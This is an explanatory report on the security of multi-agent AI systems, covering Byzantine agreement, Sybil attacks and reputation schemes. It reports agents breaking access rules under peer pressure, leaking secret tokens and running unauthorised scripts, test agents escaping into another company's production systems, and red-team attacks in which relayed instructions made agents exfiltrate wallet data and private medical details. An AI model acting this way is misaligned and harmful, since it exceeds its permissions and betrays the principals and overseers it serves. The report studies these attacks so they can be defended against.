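Laurmaa suggests that a teammate's reversal looks like a sign of new information, while arguing for breaking the rule from the beginning is easier to recognise as pressure. The test can't confirm this because it has no condition in which teammates open the folder without first promising not to. The agent may have been responding to the number of teammates who broke the rule rather than to their changes of mind.

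There are other reasons to be cautious about the 98% figure. Check Point sells software that blocks this kind of violation, and Laurmaa's article ends by recommending it. The researchers also tuned the scenario so the agent would start undecided, which made it easy to sway. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* adds that the result comes from a single model in one controlled scenario.

Direct requests from other agents sometimes work. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token. A forum of 24 other agents offered the solution, but only to agents that handed over the token and ran a setup script. The coding agents leaked the token in 15% of runs and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1-Sol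 refused in all 50 trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaking. The coding agents stood to gain from the exchange, which may be why some of them agreed while Check Point's agent refused to return a favour.

송 (2026), in *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개*, reports on a third test, in which researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere varied three influences on six models: a fellow agent's advice to skip a safety step, memories of earlier exceptions, and a superior's order to act first and get approval later. Unauthorised disclosure of confidential information rose from 16.5% with none of these influences to 60.1% with two combined, but was 50.3% with all three. These totals don't show how much the fellow agent's advice contributed.

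### Peer influence without an attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had planted a malicious agent among them. According to Laurmaa, hundreds of the agents coordinated by leaving each other notes in a shared software cache. In one message that OpenAI later published, an agent acknowledged that the exploit was outside the intended scope but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

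That message is evidence of peer influence but doesn't prove it. The agent gave two reasons, and it might have continued because of the first one alone. Check Point's test also suggests that an agent's own account is a poor guide to why it acted. Across more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of cases it gave no explanation. The researchers detected the influence only by running the same scenario with and without the reversals, which an investigator of a real incident usually can't do.

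If peer influence played a part in July, removing one bad agent might not have stopped it. In a follow-up to the Check Point test, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. One agent's violation can therefore encourage another, even if every agent has an honest owner. Laurmaa therefore recommends enforcing access rules outside the model, so that the folder stays closed whatever the agent decides.

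### The cost of stubborn agents

The simplest way to protect a group from a persuasive liar is to make the honest agents harder to persuade. Abedini and colleagues did this by changing the honest agents' prompts, which generally made attacks less successful, especially when the honest agents were both stubborn and persuasive. The change barely helped with Ministral, probably because the model had trouble keeping to the character described in its prompt.

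But the equation doesn't account for which agent is right. Suppose five of the purchasing agents wrongly believe that the certificate has lapsed. The compliance agent has called the issuer, knows that the certificate is valid and won't change its mind. In a complete network, the compliance agent has exactly the influence that the attacker had. With a susceptibility of 0.5, it moves the other five by 17%. Lowering their susceptibility to 0.2 would protect them from an attacker, but the compliance agent would then move them by less than 5%.

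Cutting links between agents to contain a lie involves a similar trade-off, because it also blocks the compliance agent's correction. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that well-connected agents spread reliable and unreliable information alike.

A stubborn agent has more influence than an agreeable one, so even an honest agent can pull the others towards its mistake if it is incompetent and refuses to change its position. If all the agents are stubborn, the group may fail to agree on questions where the evidence is unclear.

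The one-sentence warning in Becker and colleagues' debates helped against false passages with no significant downside. But those agents could often fall back on their own knowledge, which the purchasing agents can't do. A warning might make the purchasing agents doubt quote agent B, but it would make them doubt the compliance agent just as much, unless the compliance agent passed on something they could check, such as the issuer's record of the certificate.

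## Reaching agreement when some agents lie

Quote agent B could tell the coordinating agent that a certificate has lapsed and tell the compliance agent that it is valid. The two honest agents would then act on different information without knowing it. An *agreement protocol* is a set of rules for exchanging and combining messages that leaves all the honest agents with the same value, whatever the Byzantine agents send. Computer scientists proved in 1980 how many Byzantine agents such a protocol can tolerate. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how agents built on language models compare with that limit.

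### Agreement, validity and truth

A protocol achieves *agreement* if every honest agent ends up with the same value. Agreement alone is easy, since all the agents could ignore each other and answer zero. A useful protocol also needs *validity*, which requires the result to depend on the values the honest agents started with.

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) gave each agent a private value, such as a sensor reading. Agreement requires all the honest agents to end up with the same list of everyone's values. Validity requires each honest agent's entry on that list to be the value it held. A liar's entry can be anything, as long as every honest agent records the same thing.

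Neither condition ensures that the values are true. If the supplier's false page has deceived quote agent A, every honest agent records "lapsed" as A's value. The protocol then satisfies both agreement and validity, even though the certificate has not lapsed.

The agents can turn their shared list into a decision by majority vote. Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors could change such a vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. Their argument is reasonable for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but less so for a question of fact. If five honest agents vote three to two for the correct answer, "valid", two liars can make "lapsed" win by four votes to three.

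### Why three agents are not enough

Pease and colleagues proved that N agents, B of them Byzantine, can reach agreement and validity only if N is at least 3B + 1. Tolerating one liar therefore requires at least four agents, and tolerating two requires at least seven.

The case of three agents shows why. Suppose the coordinating agent tells the compliance agent and the payment agent either to buy or to wait, and the two then compare what they heard. The coordinating agent told the payment agent "buy", but the compliance agent claims that it heard "wait". The payment agent has two possible explanations:

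- The coordinating agent is honest and told both of them to buy, and the compliance agent is lying. Validity then requires the payment agent to buy.
- The coordinating agent is lying and gave them different orders, and the compliance agent is honest.

The payment agent receives the same two messages in both cases, so it has to take the same action in both, which is to buy. By the same reasoning, a compliance agent that receives "wait" from the coordinating agent has to wait, even if the payment agent claims to have received "buy". So if the coordinating agent is the liar, one honest agent buys and the other waits.

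More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep its messages consistent with either explanation. Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper proves the result rigorously, even for an unlimited number of rounds.

The result for three agents extends to larger networks. Suppose a protocol allowed six agents to tolerate two liars. Three agents could then run it, each playing two of the six parts. A single liar among the three would control only two parts, so the protocol would work and the three agents would tolerate one liar. Since that is impossible, no such protocol for six agents exists.

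Adding a fourth agent solves the problem when only one agent lies. The coordinating agent sends its order to the other three, and each of them tells the other two what it heard. Each then has three reports, counting the order it received, and follows the majority. If the coordinating agent is honest, at most one report is false, so the majority matches the real order. If the coordinating agent lies, the other three are honest and all have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. When the reports have no majority, the agents follow a default, such as waiting.

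Tolerating more liars takes more messages. The protocol needs B + 1 rounds to tolerate B liars, because agents must also relay what others say they heard. In Lamport and colleagues' version, sending one order takes 9 messages among four agents with one possible liar, and 156 among seven agents with two.

### Links, senders and signatures

The protocol assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that an agent can tell when an expected message is missing. The simplest version also assumes that every agent can write directly to every other.

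The purchasing network fails the last requirement if it is a star. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a further condition that, in networks with missing links, B must be less than half the network's *connectivity*. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut some of the others off from each other. A star has a connectivity of 1, because removing the hub separates all the rest. B must then be less than one half, so a star cannot guarantee agreement with even one Byzantine agent. A complete network of the same six agents can tolerate one.

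The protocol also assumes that the number of Byzantine agents stays within the chosen limit, but an attacker can exceed that limit by posing as many agents at once.

Unforgeable signatures change the result because an agent can't alter what another agent signed, though it can still lie about its own value or refuse to pass on a message. In the three-agent case, a lying compliance agent could no longer claim to have heard "wait", because it would need a "wait" signed by the coordinating agent. If the coordinating agent signed contradictory orders, the other two agents could show them to each other, and both would follow the default.

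Pease and colleagues found that when agents sign their messages, the honest ones can agree on a list of what everyone signed, however many liars there are. But in a later note on the paper, Lamport says that tolerating B liars requires 2B + 1 agents, probably because agents usually go on to vote. If two out of three agents are liars, the honest one can have an accurate list, but the liars still control two of its three entries.

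### Dropping the highest and lowest values

Agents that need to agree on a number, such as a delivery time, can exchange estimates and take the average, but one extreme lie can move the average a long way. To prevent this, researchers in the 1980s developed a filter that discards extreme values before averaging. Each honest agent sorts the values it received, drops the B lowest and the B highest, and uses the rest.

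If there are at most B liars, the filter removes every value outside the honest agents' range. A lie above the highest honest value could get through only if the filter dropped B other values at least as high, which would take B + 1 liars.

Suppose five honest agents estimate that the chairs will take 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 days to arrive, an average of 22. Two other agents lie, and the filter drops the two lowest and two highest estimates.

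| The two liars report | Mean of all seven values | Values the filter keeps | Filtered mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 30 | 22, 23, 24 | 23 |
| 24 and 24 | 22.6 | 22, 23, 24 | 23 |

Against the crude lie, the filter cuts the error from eight days to one. But the liars can cause the same one-day error by both reporting 24, which looks normal because an honest agent also reported 24. The filtered mean is then further from 22 than the plain mean. If the decision depends on a sharp threshold, an error of one day can be enough to change it.

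The liars can do more damage when the honest agents disagree more. If the honest estimates were 10, 16, 22, 28 and 34, their average would still be 22, but two liars who both said 34 would move the filtered mean to 28.

### When language models run the protocol

These guarantees apply to agents that follow fixed rules. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement through conversation. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents proposed a number with a short justification, read each other's proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of them voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number, which could be any number that at least one of them had started with.

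Even without any liars, the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning in the prompt that there might be Byzantine agents reduced Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. A simple program could have succeeded every time by having each agent adopt the lowest starting number.

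Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four Byzantine agents in a group with eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each setup 25 times. They report that even one Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely settled on a number that no honest agent had started with. This suggests that an attacker could block a decision more easily than steer it.

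The stopping rule made blocking easier, though. With four Byzantine agents among twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so a single honest agent that didn't could cause a timeout. But the test was lenient in requiring the Byzantine agents to send the same message to everyone. A suitable protocol would have coped with up to three Byzantine agents even if they had told different lies to different agents.

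Anand and Pappas tested a similar game with and without the filter. They used 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, in a complete network, and ran 30 trials for each number of Byzantine agents. The Byzantine agents tried to split the group by pushing some proposals up and others down. Without the filter, the agents often failed to agree even when there were few enough liars for a protocol to guarantee agreement. When ordinary code filtered the proposals before the model read them, the agents agreed in nearly every trial.

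Further tests with ten trials per setting gave similar results. With two liars, agents agreed in 100% of trials with the filter and in 0% to 80% without it, depending on the settings. The filter also worked when it dropped six values from each end, although there were at most four liars. With no liars, it raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, so part of its benefit may come from giving the model a narrower set of numbers to choose from.

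The filter kept working with more liars than the 3B + 1 bound allows. This is consistent with the bound, which only means that with that many liars, every protocol fails against some strategy. These liars used a strategy that the filter handles well. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that liars could evade the filter by staying within the range of the honest agents' values, as the two liars who say 24 do.

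Their success rate also uses a weaker criterion than Berdoz and colleagues' does. A trial counted as a success if all the honest agents ended with the same number, wherever it came from, so the rate measures agreement but not validity. The filter controls which numbers the model reads but not which number it then proposes. A firm that also wanted validity would need code to reject proposals outside the range that the filter kept.

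### Six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct results with six malicious agents out of seven. This seems to conflict with the 3B + 1 bound, under which seven agents can tolerate at most two malicious ones.

The two studies measure different things. Zheng and colleagues' agents answered questions such as mathematical word problems, which have a right answer that a single agent can work out. A group succeeded if the answer it selected was correct. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, no number is more correct than another, so an agent can't identify a liar by checking its arithmetic, and the group succeeds only if the honest agents converge. Zheng and colleagues didn't require convergence, so in one star network the group scored 100% although on average only two of its seven agents ended with the right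 answer.

The six malicious agents ran on weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had the same instructions to be helpful as the honest agent, so they weren't trying to deceive anyone either. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that strong models tended to get right and weak models tended to get wrong. The experiment is useful evidence that a group can find its most competent member, but it doesn't test resistance to liars.

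The CP-WBFT protocol gives more weight to agents with more confidence in their answers. In one version, each agent states its own confidence, and groups got 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. In the other version, a probe estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, and every group got all of its questions right. The probe needs access to those activations, which a firm wouldn't normally have for an agent supplied by another company.

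An attacker can defeat the first version by claiming to be certain. Lee and colleagues tested this with liars that gave a weak model's answers and reported a confidence of 1.0. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives, drops up to three that it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest honest agents in complete networks of seven agents, before and after six rounds of discussion.

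| Questions | Strong model | Liars | With CP-WBFT | With Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Scoring by the receiver prevented most of the damage, but in all three tests the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the others. The weaker honest agents gained from the discussion. In the first test, their accuracy rose from 26% to 34%. In a test with smaller open models, both groups improved, and the strong agents' accuracy rose from 68% to 72%.

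Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, and they warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and keep its own wrong answer. Their method also needs agents that can judge an answer by reading it, which works for a calculation but not for a report about a certificate.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question independently and separate evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. Ordinary software combines each answer's scores using a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, and selects the answer with the highest result. On 100 multiple-choice questions, the selected answer was right 71 times. Jo and Park estimate that two older voting schemes would have been right 64 and 50 times, based on assumptions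 about which answer each scheme would pick.

The test of DecentLLMs' resistance to malicious evaluators used a single question. Eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, including one in which a malicious worker had inserted advertisements and changed numbers. The malicious evaluators gave that answer full marks and all the others zero. DecentLLMs selected a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators, but with seven it selected the malicious worker's answer.

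The honest evaluators were still in the majority, by eight to seven. Because the protocol gives them all the same set of scores, they would all have named the same winner and so agreed on a bad answer. Combining the scores with an ordinary median might have prevented this. On the honest evaluators' published total scores, the median would have been 66 for the best correct answer and 39 for the malicious one.

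### Do the guarantees apply to language models?

Chu argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language models, because the protocols assume that agents are deterministic and that others can verify their behaviour. A language model can give different answers to the same question. Chu credits Jo and Park with a proof that such agents need new methods of verification. If Chu means the paper on DecentLLMs, that paper contains no such proof.

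The 3B + 1 result requires only that honest agents follow the rules for sending, relaying and combining values. They don't have to produce the same answer every time. Pease and colleagues allowed the private values to be sensor readings that differ slightly between honest agents. In their protocol for four agents, an honest agent that doesn't receive an expected message picks a value at random.

Whether an agent built on a language model meets that requirement depends on which part of it runs the protocol. Suppose quote agent A's model estimates a delivery time of 22 days on one run and 24 on another. An ordinary program can call the model once, store the answer "22", send it to the other agents, relay their messages word for word and count the results. The 22 is then A's private value, and the guarantee holds even though the model might have returned 24.

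If the model does the relaying and counting, it may miscopy a number or miscount the votes. The agent is then considered Byzantine for that run. In a network of seven, three agents making such mistakes would exceed the limit of two Byzantine agents.

In Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, code delivered the messages and counted the votes to stop, and the models did everything else. Anand and Pappas also moved the filtering into code, and agreement rose to nearly 100%. Their agents ran on a smaller model than either of the two Berdoz and colleagues used, so a better model doesn't explain the high success rate. These experiments are a good reason to let code run as much of the protocol as possible and use the model only for the answer.

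According to Zheng and colleagues, the classical protocols rely on identical copies of a program that produce identical results. Language models' output varies, so two honest models might describe the same quote in different words, and an exact comparison would treat them as disagreeing. The purchasing agents could avoid this by comparing only fixed fields, such as the price and the delivery date. Even after agreeing on the list of quotes, they could disagree about the supplier if each asked its own model to choose. A fixed rule, such as buying from the cheapest supplier with a valid certificate, would prevent that.

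Chu's other objection is stronger. The guarantees assume a fixed limit on the number of Byzantine agents, but the number can grow while the network is running if an infection spreads from one agent to the next. Identical copies of ordinary software have a similar weakness because they share the same bugs. A seventh agent would let the firm's purchasing network, if complete, tolerate two liars instead of one. But it would add little protection if all seven agents ran on the same model and fell for the same text.

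## Fake identities, borrowed reputations and false corroboration

Suppose the coordinating agent doubts quote agent B's report that the certificate has lapsed. It asks five agents on an open marketplace, each apparently buying chairs for a different firm, and most of them also answer "lapsed". Their agreement suggests that the claim is probably true, provided that three premises hold: the agents are distinct, they make their mistakes independently, and each is right more often than chance.

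If the premises hold, the argument is a good one. When five agents are each right 70% of the time, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three agents are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time, and a larger group would do better. If each agent were right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of five would be right 32% of the time, and adding more agents would lower that further.

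Suppose an attacker controls two of the five agents and makes both give the wrong answer. The majority is then right only if all three honest agents are right, which happens about 34% of the time (0.7³). The coordinating agent would do better to ask one honest agent, which is right 70% of the time. If the attacker controls three of the five, the majority is never right.

The same premises determine how much weight corroboration deserves. Suppose the coordinating agent is 50% sure that the certificate has lapsed, and three agents then tell it "lapsed". If they are independent and each is right 70% of the time, it should become about 93% sure. If all three are repeating one source that is right 70% of the time, it should be 70% sure. If one attacker runs all three and would have said "lapsed" whether or not it had, it should stay at 50%. The wording of the messages could be the same in all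 three cases.

### One attacker with many identities

Taking over three existing agents is hard, but on an open network an attacker can register new ones instead. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this method its name. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many different parties. The table shows how a vote among five honest agents, each right 70% of the time, changes as an attacker adds identities that always give the wrong answer.

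| Fake identities added | Chance that a majority gives the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 5 or more | 0% |

The marketplace would need about eight more honest agents to make up for two fake identities, and the attacker could cancel that gain by registering a few more fakes. If identities cost nothing, the attacker can always outpace the marketplace. Agreement protocols have the same weakness because the 3B + 1 bound applies to identities. A network of seven can tolerate two liars, so one attacker with three identities exceeds the limit.

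Douceur asked whether members of a network could detect fake identities without a central authority. A member can learn that two identities belong to different parties by testing them itself or relying on other members to vouch for them.

To show that identities belong to different parties, a test must require something that one party could not do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But if the weakest honest member can pass, an attacker with ten times that member's computing power can pass ten times. Whoever runs the test must also test everyone at once. Otherwise the attacker can register an unlimited number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another on the same computer.

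Vouching makes things worse. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker that gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker that can pass only one test at a time can gain extra identities if honest members run their tests at different times. With 30 honest members, it can show a different identity to each group of three and end up with ten identities, each with three honest vouchers.

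Douceur concluded that a network without a central authority can prevent these attacks only if all its members have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and the number of members who must vouch for a newcomer exceeds the number of dishonest members. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. He also pointed out that some networks implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a system that identifies members by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that hand out those addresses.

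The purchasing firm is the central authority for its own six agents, so nobody else should be able to add a seventh, but an attacker might be able to replace one of the six. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that identify an agent only by its place in the workflow. If quote agent A fails to respond and the coordinating agent tries again, the system treats whatever program answers in A's place as A. In the paper's 45 recorded runs, agents repeated failed tool calls without checking that the same program was answering. This is not evidence that anyone had exploited the missing check.

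### Reputation scores and EigenTrust

A network can give more weight to identities with a good record instead of counting every identity equally. But fake identities can inflate their reputations by rating each other if the network uses the obvious method of adding up the ratings each member receives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who uses three identities to report good experiences with a fourth.

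*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a solution for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers, some of them fake. EigenTrust weights each rating by the reputation of the member who gives it. Because that reputation depends on ratings from other members, the algorithm calculates all the reputations together.

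Each member i first subtracts its bad experiences with member j from its good ones, which gives sᵢⱼ. It then divides its trust among the members it has rated positively:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₘ max(sᵢₘ, 0)

This step gives every member the same total amount of trust to share out, so a fake identity that reports a thousand good deals with its partner has no more trust to give than one that reports a single good deal.

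The algorithm also needs a few *pre-trusted* members, such as the network's designers. They share the pre-trust pⱼ equally, and everyone else has a pⱼ of 0. Each member's score tⱼ starts at pⱼ, and the algorithm then repeats this step until the scores stop changing:

tⱼ(k + 1) = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ(k) + apⱼ

In each round, members pass their scores on to those they trust, and a fraction *a* of all the trust goes back to the pre-trusted members. A member that trusts nobody is treated as if it trusted the pre-trusted members.

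In an example marketplace with four members, P is pre-trusted, H is honest, and X and Y belong to an attacker. X once gave H good service. The table shows the final scores when a is 0.2.

| Member | Gives its trust to | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| P | H | 0.41 |
| H | P (80%) and X (20%) | 0.33 |
| X | Y | 0.15 |
| Y | X | 0.12 |

If a were 0, X and Y would end up with all the trust, because H passes some to X in every round and the pair never gives any back. With a at 0.2, they hold about 26% of it. They would have no trust if H had never rated X.

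Adding more fake identities would not increase the attacker's total, because trust enters the attacker's group only through ratings from outsiders. The new identities could only share what H gives to X. EigenTrust improves on counting votes, but it depends on the operator choosing the right pre-trusted members. If the operator had mistakenly made X the second pre-trusted member, the attacker's share would have been 63%. Kamvar and colleagues call these members essential and suggest choosing very few. Douceur's conclusion still applies to EigenTrust, since whoever picks the pre-trusted members is a central authority.

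In simulations where 40% of members uploaded only fake files and vouched for each other, EigenTrust cut the share of downloads that were fake from about 87% to about 10%. Some fakes would have remained in any case, because honest members uploaded bad files by mistake 5% of the time.

Attackers did better when they behaved well part of the time. In a network with 20 malicious members and 53 good ones, fake files reached 28% of downloads when the malicious members uploaded genuine files half the time. Attackers could also divide the work, with some uploading only genuine files and using the reputation they earned to vouch for others that uploaded only fakes. They then needed about 400 genuine uploads to produce 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker did both jobs. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues later reported that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack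 that combines two kinds of malicious member.

Newcomers are another weak point. They start with a score of zero, which would normally mean that nobody downloads from them, so EigenTrust picks a member with a score of zero 10% of the time. An attacker can fill that group with thousands of new identities, upload one fake file from each and then abandon it. Honest newcomers then rarely get a chance to earn a reputation. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new member solve a puzzle that computers can't, like the distorted text Yahoo used when people opened an email account. Such a puzzle doesn't suit AI agents, but a principal could solve it when registering one.

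The designers also acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't stop a member that sends a virus once in every hundred uploads. Quote agent B could do the same by reporting honestly on 99 small orders and lying about the one for 200 chairs. Lies are also harder to detect in the purchasing network. Someone who downloads a fake song finds out by playing it, but the firm may never learn that the cheaper supplier's certificate was valid, so it would keep giving B good ratings.

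### Attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) described attacks on a network of language-model agents that already had reputations to exploit. More than 100 agents ran on an internal Microsoft platform, each acting for a person. They used versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and became active every few minutes without being prompted. They could post on a forum, send private messages, transfer money and trade goods. They voted each other's posts up or down, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. The platform also limited tool use and imposed a 30-minute wait between posts. By the time of the tests, the agents had been conversing and forming relationships for weeks.

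The researchers sent one agent a single message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to send back private data from its principal's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. After the first step, every agent received the request from a familiar member of the network rather than the attacker.

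In the next test, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. It then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and add comments. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted the claim. Some agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

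The attacker borrowed the reputation of a real agent whose principal had neither written nor approved the post, so there was no need to create a fake identity. The 42 commenters were distinct agents but not independent, because they were all reacting to the same false claim. Microsoft Research doesn't give the exact number of agents the attacker nudged, so it's hard to tell how many joined in on their own.

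The third attack did use fake identities. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the standard registration. Each agent contacted the victim about the same invented audit, in different words, and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. A victim that tried to check the story would therefore be contacting the attacker again.

Many agents complied. One received messages from all three auditors within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with and a summary of each conversation. Another revealed its earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt, where it could influence everything the agent did afterwards. Others refused, and one of them pointed out that agreement among several senders was not a credential.

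In the last attack, the attacker obtained private information without contacting the agent that held it. The attacker told an intermediary agent that the intermediary was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup. The intermediary wrote its own friendly request instead of forwarding the message, and expanded it into a questionnaire. Over five messages, the target revealed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the intermediary passed it all on. Checking the sender's identity would not have helped the target, because the request really did come from the intermediary.

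Some agents became more cautious during the tests. One, whose only relevant instruction was to protect its principal's private data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the most popular posts, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research sees this as an early sign that a network can develop its own defences. However, the manifesto spread through popular posts, as the false accusation had, so an attacker could presumably spread bad advice the same way. The tests also had no comparison group without the manifesto, so the agents might have become more cautious for other reasons.

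These case studies come from one platform, and they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Apart from the six out of six in the relay, the report gives almost no success rates. "Many" agents believed the fake auditors, but the report doesn't specify how many the researchers tried or whether the older models were easier to fool. It also doesn't compare three auditors with one. Some victims might have handed over the same information to a single agent with an official-sounding name, in which case the false corroboration made no difference. Microsoft Research itself calls for controlled tests to measure the risks.

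### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million members. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could use a simple program to register an unlimited number of agents. People could also post as agents, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person.

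The database also contained the secret keys to every account. An attacker could have used them to post as any agent on the site, including those with the best reputations. Moltbook fixed the problems within a few hours of hearing from Wiz.

Moltbook had an average of 88 agents per owner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a handful of operators could have made the population look much larger and more independent than it was. If each agent had been given a vote, one owner with 88 agents could have outvoted 87 owners with one agent each. But owning many agents doesn't prove deception, and the average doesn't show how evenly the agents were distributed.

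In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out which agents were acting by themselves. Moltbook's agents normally woke up on a schedule, such as every four hours, so an agent acting by itself should have posted at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the time between an agent's posts by the average. A result below 0.5 counted as autonomous and a result above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% showed signs of human influence, and 29.9% were in between.

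A 44-hour shutdown tested this method, because every agent needed its owner's help to log in again afterwards. Li expected the agents that people were actively directing to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the share among all agents.

This supports the method but doesn't make 54.8% a reliable count of human-run accounts. A person can use a timer to post at regular intervals, and an agent can post irregularly because its server is unreliable. The shutdown could also distort the results. If the calculation treated it as one long interval, an agent that posted exactly every four hours throughout the two weeks would score about 1.0. Li also found no significant link between an agent's timing and signs of human involvement in its posts, such as promotional language.

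The evidence of coordination is stronger. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all the comments, often less than a second apart. After Moltbook intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. The number of comments was therefore a poor measure of opinion on the site. Even researchers who study the site can't always tell who is behind an account. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes, but did not verify that all the accounts in its data were non-human.

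### Tying identities to principals

A network can require every agent to register under a verified principal and then count principals instead of agents. On Moltbook, this would have reduced an owner's 88 votes to one. It could also have exposed the three fake auditors, if the victim could have seen that they shared an owner. But registration alone isn't enough, since every agent on Microsoft's platform already represented a human principal and the attacker still got three convincing names.

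Checking each agent's credentials separately would also miss a Sybil swarm like the one in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), in which every identity is valid by itself. The registrar has to make sure no principal signs up twice, and this is the hardest part. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that Douceur offers no method for this check and that in practice someone has to do it by hand or in person, which can be expensive and slow. If the registrar accepts companies as principals, an attacker may also be able to sign up several times by setting up several companies.

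A signature on an A2A agent card makes it harder to impersonate an established agent, but it doesn't show that two issuers are different people, so the three fake auditors could all have had properly signed cards. If an attacker steals the key, as anyone could have done on Moltbook, the false signature is indistinguishable from a real one until someone revokes the key.

Charging a fee for each identity makes it expensive to create many of them, but the fee has to reflect what the attacker stands to gain. If the chair supplier needed three false witnesses to make an extra 6,000 euros, it would still profit at any fee below 2,000 euros each. It could also reuse the identities for its next fraud. A fee of 2,000 euros would deter most honest firms from registering an agent that answers questions about chairs.

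None of these measures would have stopped the false accusation or the onboarding trick on Microsoft's platform, because the agents that spread them were real and had real principals. An agent that receives a claim from several others needs to check where each one got it, as well as each one's identity.

### Standards for agent identity

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper on identifying AI agents. In it, NIST mostly asks questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organisation, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. A registration system can't work until someone answers these questions.

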